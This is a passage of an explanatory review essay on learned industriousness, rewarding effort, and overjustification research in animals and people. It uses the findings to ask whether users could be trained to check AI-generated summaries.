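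These rats might only have learned to repeat an action, so Eisenberger and his colleagues varied how hard rats had to press a lever instead of how many times. Rats with a heavy lever often press too weakly and have to try again, so they also press more often. To control for this, the researchers paired each of them with a rat on a light lever, which had to make an extra press for each of the first rat's failed ones. When the rats were returned to a runway that no longer supplied food, those that had pressed the heavy lever ran substantially more than those that had pressed the light one.

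In the experiment most like the employee's choice, rats could press a lever hard for two pellets or lightly for one. Between two rounds of these choices, some rats had to run back and forth in a runway five times for each pellet, and others only once. Still others got free food in the runway at matching times. Only the rats that had made five trips per pellet became more willing to press hard for the larger reward, and the change lasted through all 12 test sessions.

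It may take a lot of training before effort learned in one task carries over to another. One experiment compared rats that gnawed their daily food through wire mesh with rats that ate it off the cage floor. After 27 days of this, the rats that had worked for their meals ran more than the others in a runway that no longer supplied food. When the training lasted only nine days, there was no such difference. If people are similar, a week of rewarded checks may be too short a test.

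### Experiments with people

Eisenberger and four co-authors tested the method on a psychiatric ward in *Transfer of persistence across behaviors* (1979). Twelve patients with depression sorted cards for a psychologist, who thanked them for each completed set. An attendant then asked some of them to help with cleaning and other chores. The attendant praised one group after every chore and another after every four or five. A third group received the ward's usual treatment. When the psychologist brought the cards back, the patients who had been praised after every four or five chores spent more time sorting than either of the other groups. The advantage shrank over the four sessions but did not disappear. With only 12 patients in three groups, a few unusual individuals could have produced the difference.

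The same researchers gave children with learning disabilities tokens for learning words. Some earned a token for each correct word and others one for every four or five. In a later 50-minute mathematics test, the second group worked for much more of the time and solved many more problems, according to a classroom aide who did not know which child was in which group. The teacher was still giving tokens during the test, so the children were still working for a reward.

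In *Effort Training Increases Generalized Self-Control* (Eisenberger, Mitchell and Masterson, 1985), children of about seven to nine chose between copying nonsense words for a larger sum of money and waiting for the same length of time for a smaller sum. Over the next few days, some earned money for doing well at demanding versions of three other tasks (counting objects, remembering pictures and matching shapes), while others did easy versions or none. When the children were given the original choice again, only those who had done the demanding versions chose copying more often than before. Copying nonsense words is dull but not difficult, much like comparing the figures in a summary with those in a report. However, the copying always earned extra money, whereas the employee will get nothing extra for most of her checks.

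An experiment with college students separated the effect of hard work from the effect of success. People fail more often at hard anagrams than at easy ones, and failure might itself affect how long they persist. The researchers therefore paired each student who worked on hard anagrams with a partner, who got an easy anagram whenever the first student succeeded and an impossible one whenever the first student failed. Both had the same sequence of successes and failures, but only the first succeeded through hard work. The students who had solved hard anagrams later persisted longer than their partners at visual puzzles that had no solution.

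In 1983, Eisenberger and Fred Masterson tested whether working hard on one task makes people more honest on another. One group of students worked on difficult mathematics and perceptual problems, a second group worked on easy versions, and a third had no training. All of them then attempted anagrams that were almost impossible in the time allowed. After each anagram they saw the answer and marked whether they had found it themselves, so cheating was easy. Most of them cheated, but those who had worked on difficult problems falsely claimed fewer solutions. Eisenberger's explanation is that honest work had become less unpleasant to them compared with cheating.

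A follow-up experiment in 1985 measured how long students worked on unsolvable anagrams before cheating. Without training, students with a strong work ethic held out almost twice as long as the rest. Training on hard problems made students with a weak work ethic hold out considerably longer, but had no reliable effect on the others. If checking AI works the same way, effort training might help users who rarely check much more than those who already do.

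The cheating experiments resemble AI use in that the students saw a finished answer they could pass off as their own work, but the students knew that doing so was dishonest. The employee does nothing dishonest when she forwards a summary unread, so training that made people more honest would not necessarily make them check AI output.

### What makes effort transfer further

In one experiment, some female students practised a single kind of hard task, while others did the same number of trials on a mixture of anagrams, mathematics and perceptual problems. Those who did the mixture later wrote the longest and best essays. On this evidence, a tool that rewards only checking figures might do less to encourage checking in general than one that also rewards opening sources and testing arguments.

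What people tell themselves can also help the effect spread to other tasks. Children learned to tell themselves, after succeeding at a memory task, either that trying hard helped them remember pictures or that it helped them in all their school work. Those who used the broader statement later chose more effort in a different task than the others did.

Learning-disabled children who earned points for reading accurately later produced more accurate drawings and stories, while those who earned points for reading fast wrote their stories faster. If the employee's software rewarded the number of summaries she checked in an hour, it might therefore teach her to check quickly rather than accurately.

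People can also learn to associate effort with whoever asks for it. Two experimenters took turns asking students to find small differences between pairs of cartoon drawings, a task fairly similar to comparing a summary with its source. One experimenter always required five differences and the other required only one. Students later wrote longer and better essays for the experimenter who had required five. This suggests the employee might work harder in the program that rewarded her checks without becoming more careful anywhere else.

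The experiments are reasonable evidence that rewarding hard work can increase effort at other tasks. But Eisenberger and his collaborators ran most of them, and his review describes results as greater or substantially greater while giving hardly any sample sizes or effect sizes. In at least one later study, this kind of training reduced effort. The experiments also measured what animals and people did, not how the effort felt, so they may have worked harder for some reason other than effort becoming rewarding. None of the experiments involved checking an AI system's work.

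### Learning that hard work pays

People might simply learn a rule about when to persist. A student who solves several hard problems may conclude that problems in this laboratory can be solved with persistence, and so spend longer on an impossible one, though the effort could feel as unpleasant as before. The experiment with the two experimenters fits this account well, since students could easily learn which of them expected more.

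Eisenberger accepts that rule learning may contribute but doubts that it fully explains the results. The rats that chose between one pellet and two had already tried both options many times and knew how much food each gave. The children had also tried both copying and waiting. Training on another task taught them nothing new about these rewards, yet it changed their choices. This is a good argument against explaining the change by a learned rule about rewards, but it is weaker for the experiments with unsolvable puzzles, where participants could reasonably have expected persistence to work.

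Another possibility is that solving hard problems makes people more confident that they can solve others. But confidence doesn't easily explain why the children chose to copy nonsense words, because all of them had already shown they could.

Checking might also come to feel less demanding without the effort becoming more rewarding. In *Training Willpower*, Audiffren, André and Baumeister (2022) distinguish two ways in which training could increase effort: the brain may become more efficient at the work, which makes it less demanding, or reward may raise the value of the effort. Eisenberger's theory concerns the second. Lowering how demanding the work feels to the employee from 0.6 to 0.3 would affect her choice as much as raising the value of effort from 0 to 0.3. The two changes might transfer differently to other work, though. Becoming quicker at reading engineering reports would make those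 reports easier to check but might not help with legal ones.

*Regular Exercise Enhances Task-Based Industriousness in Laboratory Rats* (Laurence, Labuschagne and colleagues, 2015) shows how hard it is to separate these possibilities. Eight rats ran in running balls for 20 minutes a day, five days a week, while eight others sat in similar balls that did not move. In a maze, the exercised rats chose more often than the others to climb a 20 cm barrier for six food pellets rather than take two without climbing. But they also chose the six pellets more often when there was no barrier, so they may have been better at learning where the food was, or wanted it more. The rats also got no food for running, so the study is weak evidence that effort gained its value from a reward.

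### Rewards that seem better after effort

The contrast explanation, in which a reward seems better after hard work, could also account for some of the evidence for learned industriousness. If the rats that ran five times for each pellet came to value pellets more, they would have been willing to do more hard pressing for a second pellet, even if pressing felt no better.

Clement, Feltus and colleagues (2000), in *"Work ethic" in pigeons*, reported an example of contrast. On some trials, pigeons pecked once to bring up a pair of coloured lights. On others, they pecked 20 times to bring up a different pair. One light in each pair led to food, and the pigeons learned to choose it. When the researchers later offered the two food lights together, the pigeons preferred the one that had followed 20 pecks, although both had led to the same food. Zentall, in *Animals Prefer Reinforcement that Follows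 Greater Effort*, says his laboratory has found similar effects in children and adults. He favours contrast over effort justification as the explanation for the effect in pigeons.

Others could not repeat the finding. *Failure to replicate the "work ethic" effect in pigeons* (2007) describes six unsuccessful attempts. In five of them, pigeons pecked once to get one pair of lights and 20 or 40 times to get the other, and on average they mostly had no preference between the food lights. The sixth used a slightly different procedure that also tested whether the pigeons disliked the extra work. They apparently did, because they took considerably longer to start pecking when many pecks were required, but they still didn't prefer the light that followed the extra work.

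The original laboratory replied that other experiments supported the effect and that the new pigeons might have had too little training. Vasconcelos, Urcuioli and Lionello-DeNolf (2007), in *When Is a Failure to Replicate Not a Type II Error?*, maintained that the original result may have been a false positive. The dispute remains unresolved. One later experiment found a reliable preference, while another found none even after at least 60 extra training sessions. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a later review from the original laboratory, still lists the effect among the biases that pigeons share with people.

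The pigeons therefore add little to the evidence that effort increases the value of its result. Their indifference does not count against learned industriousness, which concerns the feeling of effort, not the lights that follow it. If anything, it weakens that competing explanation, as does an older experiment in which rats reached food along a level or a sloping alley. The rats preferred the level alley, which suggests they disliked the climb, but showed no preference for the box where they had eaten after climbing.

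### Rewarding hard tasks or hard work

The classic experiments usually varied a task's difficulty, which Inzlicht and colleagues call demand, and assumed that effort varied with it. When a student is praised after working hard on difficult mathematics, she could come to associate the praise with either her effort or the difficulty of the task. Transfer from a runway to a lever rules out an association with one particular task, but not an association with difficulty, which many tasks could share.

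This distinction matters for checking AI output. If the employee has learned to value the feeling of effort, she should be more willing to check whatever is in front of her. If she has learned to associate reward with tasks that look hard, she might happily take on a dense table of repair costs but still forward a fluent half-page summary without checking it, because it doesn't look hard. To separate the two, experimenters have to base the reward on how much effort people exert instead of how hard the task is. Some experiments since 2022 have done this.

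### Learning when effort is worth it

A more recent theory explains how people could learn to work harder without coming to mind effort less. Working out the expected value of control afresh for every decision would itself take time and effort. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, propose that people learn a shortcut. They notice features of a situation and estimate from past experience how much effort usually pays when those features are present. In much simplified notation:

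Learned value of control = Σᵢ (wᵢ × featureᵢ) − Cost(effort)

Each feature counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and its weight wᵢ is how much it adds to the expected payoff of effort. After each experience, people adjust the weights to fit the reward they received. The employee might learn that checking tends to be rewarded when a summary contains repair costs but rarely is when it gives only an inspection date. The model reproduced results from five earlier experiments on attention and distraction better than a model based on simple associations between stimuli, actions and rewards.

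In this model, learning changes the employee's prediction of what effort will bring, but it does not make effort itself less aversive. The model is therefore a more exact version of the idea that people learn when hard work is rewarded. It can also include a weight for effort itself that applies in every situation. If experience raised that weight, a person would work harder at everything, just as someone with learned industriousness would. The model and the theory of learned industriousness still differ over what happens when the employee knows for certain that a check will bring her nothing. Effort that has become a secondary reinforcer would still have some value to her, whereas a prediction of reward should disappear once she knows it is false.

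Learning from features can lead people to work too hard. In *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021) showed people colour words printed in mismatched colours. On each trial, participants could read the word, which is easy, or name the colour, which takes more mental control. Only one of the two earned points, and participants had to learn which one from the colours and words.

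In the first phase, certain colours predicted that naming the colour would earn points, and so did certain words. In the second phase, these colours and words appeared together for the first time, and reading the word earned points instead. If someone has learned that the colour and the word each predict 5 points for naming the colour, and she simply adds these up, she will expect 10 points for naming it when they appear together, but she will get none.

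Participants made this mistake, choosing the harder task more often for these combinations than for comparison stimuli for which reading was also rewarded but neither feature had signalled a reward for effort. In the second phase, stimuli with only one of the two features, for which the harder task was still rewarded, made up 0%, 20% or 50% of trials, depending on the group. Participants who saw more of these stimuli made the mistake more often and earned fewer points.

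The result is good evidence that people can learn to exert effort where it is not rewarded. It is hard to attribute to laziness or tiredness, which would have made participants more likely to choose reading. It does not show that they enjoyed the effort or had stopped minding it, because they may simply have expected points. A user could make the same mistake when checking AI output. Suppose the employee has caught errors in summaries with repair costs and in summaries of scanned reports. The company then installs software that reliably verifies the costs in scanned reports. She may expect checking to be most useful for summaries with both features, although these no longer need it. Participants in the experiment improved over the second phase as they saw which choices earned points. She would find it harder to improve, because she could not tell a needless check from a useful one that happened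 to find no error.

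## Whether rewarded effort is later chosen and enjoyed without reward

The classic experiments on learned industriousness rewarded people for hard tasks. In *Rewarding cognitive effort increases the intrinsic value of mental labor* (2022), Clay, Mlynski and colleagues tried to reward effort itself, using a cardiac measure, and then offered participants new, unpaid work.

### Paying people for effort

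In their laboratory experiment, 121 students at a German university did a memory task. Letters appeared on a screen one at a time, and participants pressed a key whenever a letter matched the one shown a certain number of letters earlier. That number ranged from one at the easiest level to three at the hardest. At the hardest level, they had to keep the last three letters in mind and update them every two and a half seconds. Participants did five rounds at each of three levels, in random order, and after each round the screen showed how much money they had earned.

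Clay and colleagues measured effort by the pre-ejection period, the time between the electrical signal that makes the heart's left ventricle contract and the moment blood leaves it. This interval gets shorter when people work harder, because their nervous system makes the heart contract more forcefully. The researchers compared each person's interval during each round with that person's interval at rest. In principle, the measure can distinguish effort from how demanding a round is, because someone who gives up on a hard round should show little or no shortening.

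For about half the participants, the level set the payment range for each round, and the heart measure determined whether they got the bottom, middle or top of that range. The easiest level paid 1 to 5 cents, the middle level 10 to 15 and the hardest 40 to 60. At the hardest level, an interval at most 2.5 milliseconds shorter than at rest earned 40 cents, and one more than 4 milliseconds shorter earned 60. The control group received random payments from the same ranges. Accuracy hardly affected payment in either group, because participants only had to get half of their responses right, which they did in more than 99% of rounds. Participants knew that they would earn money after each round but not what determined the amount.

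This scheme paid mostly for difficulty. A participant earned 40 cents for almost no effort at the hardest level but 15 cents for great effort at the middle level. If the three amounts within each range had been equally common, the difficulty level would have accounted for about 94% of the variation in payments and the heart measure for the other 6%. Participants could as easily have learned that hard rounds pay well as that effort pays well, although Clay and colleagues describe the reward as directly contingent on effort.

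After the memory task, participants took an unpaid maths test. They added up four numbers shown one after another, 50 times, and chose the difficulty themselves. The easiest of the five levels used numbers from 1 to 3, and the hardest used 7 to 35. Clay and colleagues told participants that they would earn nothing, would not learn how well they had done and could not be observed. The last claim was untrue, but it gave participants less reason to choose hard problems to impress somebody. The researchers left out seven people who thought the experimenter could watch them and one who still expected money.

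### Harder choices without pay

Participants in the effort-reward group chose an average difficulty level of 3.10, compared with 2.87 in the control group. If the reward had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time (P = 0.029). This calculation adjusts for how good participants thought they were at maths, because people who think they are good at maths tend to choose harder problems. Without the adjustment, the result just misses the conventional threshold of 0.05 (P = 0.055). Participants rated their ability after the maths test, so doing the test could have influenced their ratings, but this is a minor worry because Clay and colleagues found no difference between the groups' ratings.

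At any given level, the effort-reward group solved as many problems as the control group, and their hearts responded as strongly. Since they chose harder problems on average, they presumably put in more effort overall.

One exploratory result suggests that the heart-based payments had an effect of their own, but it may well be chance. In the effort-reward group, people who had worked harder at the memory task than was usual for the level tended to choose harder maths problems later (a correlation of 0.26). In the control group the correlation was zero. This is roughly what one would expect if paid effort had become attractive, but the difference between the two correlations was not statistically significant (P = 0.19).

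Clay and colleagues then ran five versions of the experiment online, with 1,457 participants in total. They could not measure heart activity remotely, so the reward group's payments depended only on difficulty. The table shows the results, again adjusted for participants' ratings of their maths ability. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, and a positive value means the reward group chose harder problems.

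| Online experiment | Participants | Effect size (d) | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2a | 228 | 0.23 | 0.083 |
| 2b | 255 | 0.04 | 0.75 |
| 2c | 241 | 0.29 | 0.026 |
| 2d | 233 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| 2e | 500 | 0.29 | 0.001 |
| All five | 1,457 | 0.22 | <0.0001 |

Only two of the five online experiments were significant by themselves, which is about what we should expect if the true effect is 0.22. An experiment with about 240 people would detect an effect of that size roughly 40% of the time, and one with 500 people roughly 70% of the time, so the expected number of significant results among the five is 2.3. All five effects were positive and varied no more than expected by chance. Clay and colleagues say that these were all the studies they conducted online with this method, and they registered their plans for the last four in advance. Together, these facts make the pooled result (95% confidence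 interval 0.12 to 0.33) more convincing than the laboratory experiment.

One exclusion rule could have favoured the hypothesis. Online participants had to earn at least 200 cents in the memory task to stay in the analysis. People in the reward group lost 40 to 60 cents each time they failed one of the hardest rounds, so several failures could easily put them below the limit. In the control group, whether people who failed those rounds fell below it was largely a matter of luck. The rule may therefore have removed more people who were bad at hard tasks from the reward group than from the control group, leaving those who would have chosen harder problems anyway. The final groups were similar in size (745 and 712), so any bias is probably small.

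An effect of 0.22 is also small. If one person were drawn at random from each group, the one from the reward group would have chosen harder problems than the other about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. If 30 of the insurance company's 100 claims handlers check their summaries, and willingness to check is normally distributed, training that raises it by 0.22 standard deviations would bring the number to about 38. Eight more people checking would be worth having if the training is cheap. But this assumes that training would affect checking as much as it affected choices between sums, which is a guess. The effect on checking would probably be smaller.

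### The choice of comparison group

The control group was paid at random, so its hardest rounds paid no more on average than its easiest. Participants in that group could have learned that hard work is pointless and chosen easier sums as a result. Part of the difference between the groups would then come from the control group becoming less willing to work. An additional group that did the memory task without pay would have helped to show which group had changed. Random pay is also an unrealistic alternative, because most employers would pay for results if they didn't pay for effort.

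Lin, Westbrook, Fan and Inzlicht (2024) made a more realistic comparison, between rewarding people for choosing hard tasks and rewarding them for performing well. They describe their evidence as limited for near transfer (an effect on tasks much like the trained one) and otherwise mixed. Kraus, Mlynski and colleagues (2025), in *The pleasure of effort*, describe the findings as similar to those of Clay and colleagues but weaker. This makes sense because performing well usually takes effort, so people paid for good performance are also being paid for some effort, whereas people paid at random earn no more by working hard than by coasting. An effect of 0.22 probably overstates what a company would gain by rewarding effort instead of results.

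### Wanting and liking

People who choose harder problems do not necessarily enjoy them. Researchers who study reward distinguish wanting, the motivation to pursue something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The employee could feel drawn to open the engineer's report and still find reading it tedious. Clay and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate wanting from liking. People might have come to enjoy effort, or effort might have become a cue of coming reward, which would motivate them without any pleasure.

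Kraus and colleagues, four of whom were among the five who wrote the earlier paper, tested directly whether people come to enjoy effort that has been rewarded. Their 194 participants did the same kind of memory task, this time with four difficulty levels. Participants in the effort group earned one cent for every 0.2 milliseconds by which their pre-ejection period was shorter than at rest. Someone whose interval shortened by 7.6 milliseconds got 38 cents, whatever the level. Hard rounds could still pay somewhat more, because people tend to work harder at them, but the level no longer set the range of possible payments. This scheme rewards effort itself much better than the one Clay and colleagues used. Each control participant received the same set of payments as an earlier participant in the effort group, shuffled across rounds.

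Everyone then worked on 40 unpaid addition problems, half easy and half hard, and received no feedback. Unlike in the earlier experiments, participants did not choose the difficulty, so this study cannot show whether people seek out effort, even though its reward was cleaner. The program kept the hard problems very difficult by making them harder whenever a participant got more than 20% of them right.

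Kraus and colleagues used electrodes on the face to record activity in the zygomaticus major, a muscle used in smiling, and the corrugator supercilii, used in frowning. They analysed both muscles when the screen announced the level, while the participant was solving a problem, and in the seven seconds after the answer. Participants also rated how much they wanted to work on problems of the announced level and, after each problem, how much they had liked solving it.

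Before collecting data, Kraus and colleagues registered four predictions. They expected the effort group to show more activity in the smiling muscle, show less in the frowning muscle, want to solve the problems more, and like solving them more. Only the first prediction was supported, and only in part. The smiling muscle was more active in the effort group after participants answered, but not when the difficulty level was announced or while they worked. Measured as a percentage of each participant's resting activity, the difference between the groups was 11.7 points after hard problems (P < 0.001). The difference after easy problems was 5.1 points, which could be chance. Frowning muscle activity did not differ between the groups at any point. Ratings of wanting and liking did not differ either, and Bayesian analyses of these ratings strongly favoured no difference.

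The smiling result is one positive finding among six comparisons (two muscles at three points), so it needs a correction for multiple testing. Kraus and colleagues say they applied one, but the corrected P value they give for the larger effect after hard problems, 0.024, is the same as the uncorrected value in their table. Multiplying by six, a crude and strict correction, raises it to 0.14. The overall difference between the groups after answering is still significant with this correction, as its P value rises from 0.003 to 0.018. So there is fair evidence that the effort group smiled more once a problem was over, but weak evidence that the difference was larger after hard problems.

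It is also uncertain what the extra activity means. The smiling muscle can tense from strain at the end of a very demanding task, as Kraus and colleagues note when discussing a slight increase in the control group. They argue that the activity reflected pleasure in the effort group because it was associated with liking the hard problems. Their table shows that participants in the effort group who smiled more on average also rated hard problems higher. It does not reliably show that a given participant smiled more after the problems she liked more (P = 0.13). A link within each participant would be better evidence that the muscle activity reflected enjoyment, since people who smile a lot may differ from others in many ways.

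On the contrast explanation, the smiles could also be relief that a hard sum was over. Kraus and colleagues reply that people who smiled out of relief should have disliked the problems, whereas those who smiled more liked them more. But relief might also lead people to rate a problem generously just after finishing it. A better reply is that both groups worked equally hard at the same sums, so relief alone does not explain why one group smiled more.

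Kraus and colleagues also excluded more people from the effort group (11) than from the control group (three), a difference unlikely to be due to chance (P = 0.026). Five of the 11 had faulty heart electrodes, while nobody in the control group did. Kraus and colleagues attribute this to bad luck. Another possible reason is that the effort group's payments depended on a live heart signal, so a loose electrode made the session unusable, whereas the control group's payments were already fixed. Neither explanation suggests that the excluded people would have smiled less, but the imbalance is another reason to want a replication.

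If the result is real, the pleasure came after the work, just as the money had in training. Kraus and colleagues suggest that people had come to find it rewarding to have made an effort, rather than to be making one. An employee trained this way might feel a brief satisfaction on closing the report, but she would not look forward to opening it or enjoy comparing the figures. Enjoyment during the check is the most ambitious of the three senses of "rewarding", and the study found no sign of it.

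### Praise while people work

Garg and Schooler (2026), in *Breaking Procrastination Down*, asked 238 online participants about effort on a task from their own lives. Each participant named something they had been putting off, such as a chore or a piece of work, and spent 15 minutes on it. One group simply worked on the task. A second group recalled the satisfaction of crossing items off a list, divided the task into three to five steps and worked through them one at a time. A third group did the same and also saw a short congratulatory message after each step.

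Halfway through, participants who received praise rated their desire to continue at 7.43 on average, compared with 6.49 for those who only had steps and 4.27 for those who simply worked. Afterwards, the praised group rated their enjoyment of the effort at 5.39 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for the group with steps alone and 4.67 for the group that simply worked. For enjoyment, only the difference between the praised group and the group that simply worked was statistically significant. All three groups reported putting in about the same amount of effort.

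The groups did not differ significantly on the main measure of how rewarding effort felt, which combined three items (P = 0.075). Garg and Schooler then dropped the item "I put a lot of effort into this task" because it measures how hard people worked, not how they felt about it. On the remaining two items, the praised group scored higher than the group with steps alone (P = 0.031). Dropping the item is sensible, but they had not preregistered the study, so readers cannot know whether they would have dropped it if the first result had been significant.

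The groups may also have differed from the start. Garg and Schooler advertised the three conditions as separate studies that were open at the same time, and participants picked one. The advertisements had the same description, which makes a large bias unlikely, but letting participants choose is still weaker than random assignment. Participants also knew they were being praised, and they may have credited the pleasure of being told "well done" to the effort. Inzlicht and colleagues consider this kind of misattribution as a way to explain away the effort paradox.

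The study had no later task without praise, so it does not show that praise would have any effect after it stops. Garg and Schooler doubt that participants learned anything new in 15 minutes, and suggest that praise revived associations they already had between effort and reward. Praise also did not make the task less unpleasant, since participants' dislike of it fell slightly in every group, with no reliable difference between groups. Nor did praise affect how many people finished, which was more than 90% in each group.

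For checking AI, the study suggests that a few words of encouragement might make a user more willing to continue a check she has already started. It does not show whether she would start the next one unprompted.

### Eight weeks of unrewarded effort

The laboratory sessions were short, so a weak result might only mean too little training. In *An 8-week jump training did not boost effort value*, Stähler, Bieleke and colleagues (2026) trained people for much longer, though the effort was physical. They randomly assigned 62 young adults to a control group or to intense jump training for about 15 minutes three times a week. Before and after the eight weeks, everyone rode an exercise bike at three set intensities and then for ten minutes at an intensity they chose. While riding, they answered the question "How much do you like exerting yourself right now?" on a scale from −5 to +5.

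The researchers found none of the training effects they were looking for. On the free ride, average liking went from 2.11 to 2.21 in the training group and from 1.21 to 1.13 in the control group. The data favoured no training effect on liking by about 7.5 to 1 and also counted against any effect on how hard people chose to pedal. Brain measurements during the set intervals showed no training effect either. Participants attended 92% of the sessions, so skipped exercise does not explain the result. Still, 62 people are too few to rule out an effect as small as the one Clay and colleagues found.

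The study is only weak evidence against learned industriousness, because nobody rewarded the participants for jumping. Stähler and colleagues had hoped that getting fitter would be reward enough, but participants learned to jump higher without improving their general fitness. Stähler and colleagues also suggest that the training may have been too intense, and that young adults may be less open to this kind of learning than adolescents. They add that people may value effort more in retrospect than while they are making it, which would fit Kraus and colleagues' finding that participants smiled only once the work was over.

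Stähler and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which inactive people followed a gentle exercise programme for three months. Afterwards, how much effort an option took influenced their decisions less, even though they had received no explicit reward. But that study measured near transfer, meaning whether exercise made people mind the effort of exercise less, while the jump study tested whether jumping changed how people felt about cycling.

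The null result suggests that practice alone may not be enough. An insurance company that made its staff check every summary for two months, without any reward or visible benefit, should not expect them to like the effort any better. The staff might still check more because they had become quicker at it, just as participants got better at jumping.

### Valuing effort or expecting a reward

If the effect in the maths test is real, people may have chosen harder problems because effort had become valuable to them, or because they had learned that hard tasks bring money. Clay and colleagues argue against the second explanation on the grounds that participants knew there was no more money to earn. This rules out a conscious expectation of pay for most of them, but not an unconscious one, and the theory itself comes close to describing effort's value in those terms. Audiffren and colleagues explain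 learned industriousness as the feeling of effort raising the expectation of a large reward once the task is done. If people don't notice that expectation, it is hard to say how it differs from valuing effort.

Clay and colleagues concede that participants may have associated reward with demanding tasks instead of with effort. They say this association would have to work like a habit to affect unpaid choices, which they think is unlikely after only 15 minutes of training. They may be right, but 15 minutes also seems short for effort to become rewarding in itself, as their own explanation requires.

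In the laboratory, the difference between the groups showed no sign of shrinking over 50 unpaid problems, and online it grew, if anything. A simple learning account predicts that it should shrink, because a secondary reinforcer gradually loses its value when rewards stop. The learning may have been unusually durable. Participants may also have concluded something that unpaid problems gave them no reason to revise, such as that this was the kind of study in which people take on hard tasks, since the payments had indicated that the hard rounds were the ones that counted. Telling people that nobody is watching removes some of the pressure to behave well, but they may still want to do what seems appropriate.

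Clay and colleagues found that, in the laboratory, the effort-reward group described themselves as more motivated by achievement than the control group did (3.18 against 2.90 on a four-point scale). The groups did not differ in the two online experiments that included the same questionnaire, so the laboratory result is probably only weak evidence that rewarding effort changes how people see themselves.

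A better experiment would pay people according to their heart response, as Kraus and colleagues did, but on rounds that were all equally difficult. Participants could then learn that effort pays but not that hard tasks pay. Afterwards they would choose between easy and hard problems without pay, as in the experiments by Clay and colleagues. If they chose harder problems than a control group did, a learned association between difficulty and pay could not explain it.

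Nearly all of the evidence on choices comes from experiments that paid people for difficulty. Until someone runs a different kind of experiment, it is safer to assume that the training teaches people to favour hard tasks, which would not help them check a fluent summary that looks easy.

### How long and how far

These experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day. The laboratory maths test took about 20 minutes and came directly after the training, and Kraus and colleagues also measured everything in one session. Only the jump study covered weeks, and it involved no rewards. The rats that worked for their food needed more than nine days of training before their effort carried over to another task. That could be a hopeful sign, since people who respond a little to 15 minutes of reward might respond more to months of it. But it is equally possible that the effect comes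 from having just been rewarded for hard rounds and wears off by the time people get home.

The effect also transferred between fairly similar tasks. Remembering letters and adding up numbers are different, but both involve sitting at a computer and holding several items in mind while new ones appear. The same researchers gave participants both tasks in the same session. Checking a summary against a 40-page report takes much longer, requires judgement about what matters and competes with other work. The sums were also labelled by difficulty from 1 to 5, whereas an employee often can't tell beforehand how hard a check will be.

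An AI tool could be useful without transfer to a different task. It would reward the employee for checking summaries, then stop the rewards and rely on her to keep checking them. That sounds easier to achieve, but Clay and colleagues deliberately avoided testing it. They used a different task because people who have been paid for an activity may lose interest in it once the pay stops, even if they have come to value effort in general.

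## When reward reduces interest in the rewarded task

Psychologists call this loss of interest overjustification, after one explanation of it. Someone who receives money for an activity she already enjoys has more reason to do it than she needs, so she may come to think she does it for the money. Once the money stops, she no longer sees a reason to continue.

### Deci's puzzle experiment

Edward Deci published the classic experiment in 1971. Twenty-four students each came to three sessions and tried to arrange puzzle pieces into various shapes. In the second session, half of them earned a dollar for each shape they completed, while the other half were never paid for the puzzles. Partway through every session, the experimenter left the room for eight minutes and told the student to do as he or she liked. The student could read magazines or keep working on the puzzle. Deci used the time students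 spent on the puzzle during this break to measure intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable.

The paid students spent less of the break on the puzzle in the third session, after the pay had stopped, than in the first. The unpaid students spent slightly more. With so few students, the difference could easily have been due to chance, but many researchers later used the same method. A company would need a similar test once it stopped rewarding checks.

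*Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), a chapter on Deci's experiments, says people lost interest because they felt controlled, which eroded their sense of initiative and volition. This idea became part of cognitive evaluation theory, which holds that a reward can reduce interest by making people feel controlled, as money promised in advance tends to do, or increase it by showing them that they are good at something, as sincere praise tends to do. A simpler explanation is that a student who has just earned a dollar per shape thinks that solving another for nothing is a bad deal. A changed view of why one does something might last longer than that feeling.

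### The size of the effect

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*. They distinguished rewards for doing a task at all, for completing it and for doing it well. All three reduced how much people later chose to do the task, with effect sizes (d) of −0.40, −0.36 and −0.28. For the employee, these rewards would roughly correspond to paying her for time spent comparing, for each summary she finishes checking and for checking accurately. Rewards for doing the task and for completing it also reduced how interesting people said it was, but by less (−0.15 and −0.17).

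Positive feedback, by contrast, increased both later choice of the task (0.33) and reported interest in it (0.31), though it tended to have less effect on children than on college students.

These effects are larger than the 0.22 shift toward harder sums that came from paying people for hard memory rounds. If, as before, 30 of the company's 100 claims handlers check their summaries, a shift of −0.36 would reduce that number to about 19, and a shift of 0.33 would raise it to about 42. However, most of these experiments used tasks that participants found interesting, and claims handlers may not find checking a summary interesting.

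### What the two sides disagreed about

Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a very different conclusion in a 1994 meta-analysis of about 100 studies. According to Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), they found that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall, told teachers that they had no reason to resist incentive systems, and recommended abandoning cognitive evaluation theory. Cameron and Pierce (1996) replied to several critics in *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, arguing that the only negative effect occurs in a narrow set of circumstances that are easy to avoid. Eisenberger and Cameron reached much the same conclusion from a review of 25 years of research in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*. Eisenberger, who proposed learned industriousness and was the leading advocate of rewarding effort, was also a leading critic of the evidence that rewards do harm.

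Part of the dispute was about which studies to average. The 1994 analysis combined dull tasks with interesting ones. Deci and his co-authors objected that a reward can hardly reduce interest in a task nobody found interesting, so the dull tasks hid the effect. Cameron, Banko and Pierce then analysed the two kinds of task separately in *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001). Rewards increased later choice of dull tasks. On interesting tasks, praise helped, but tangible rewards did harm when people expected them and the rewards depended only loosely on how well people did.

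The two sides therefore agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that praise helps and that expecting a tangible reward for simply doing an interesting task does harm. They disagree about whether that harm is typical or exceptional. The disagreement hardly matters to a software designer, because the obvious scheme, in which users know that each check earns points, meets every condition for harm except possibly one: users may not find checking interesting in the first place.

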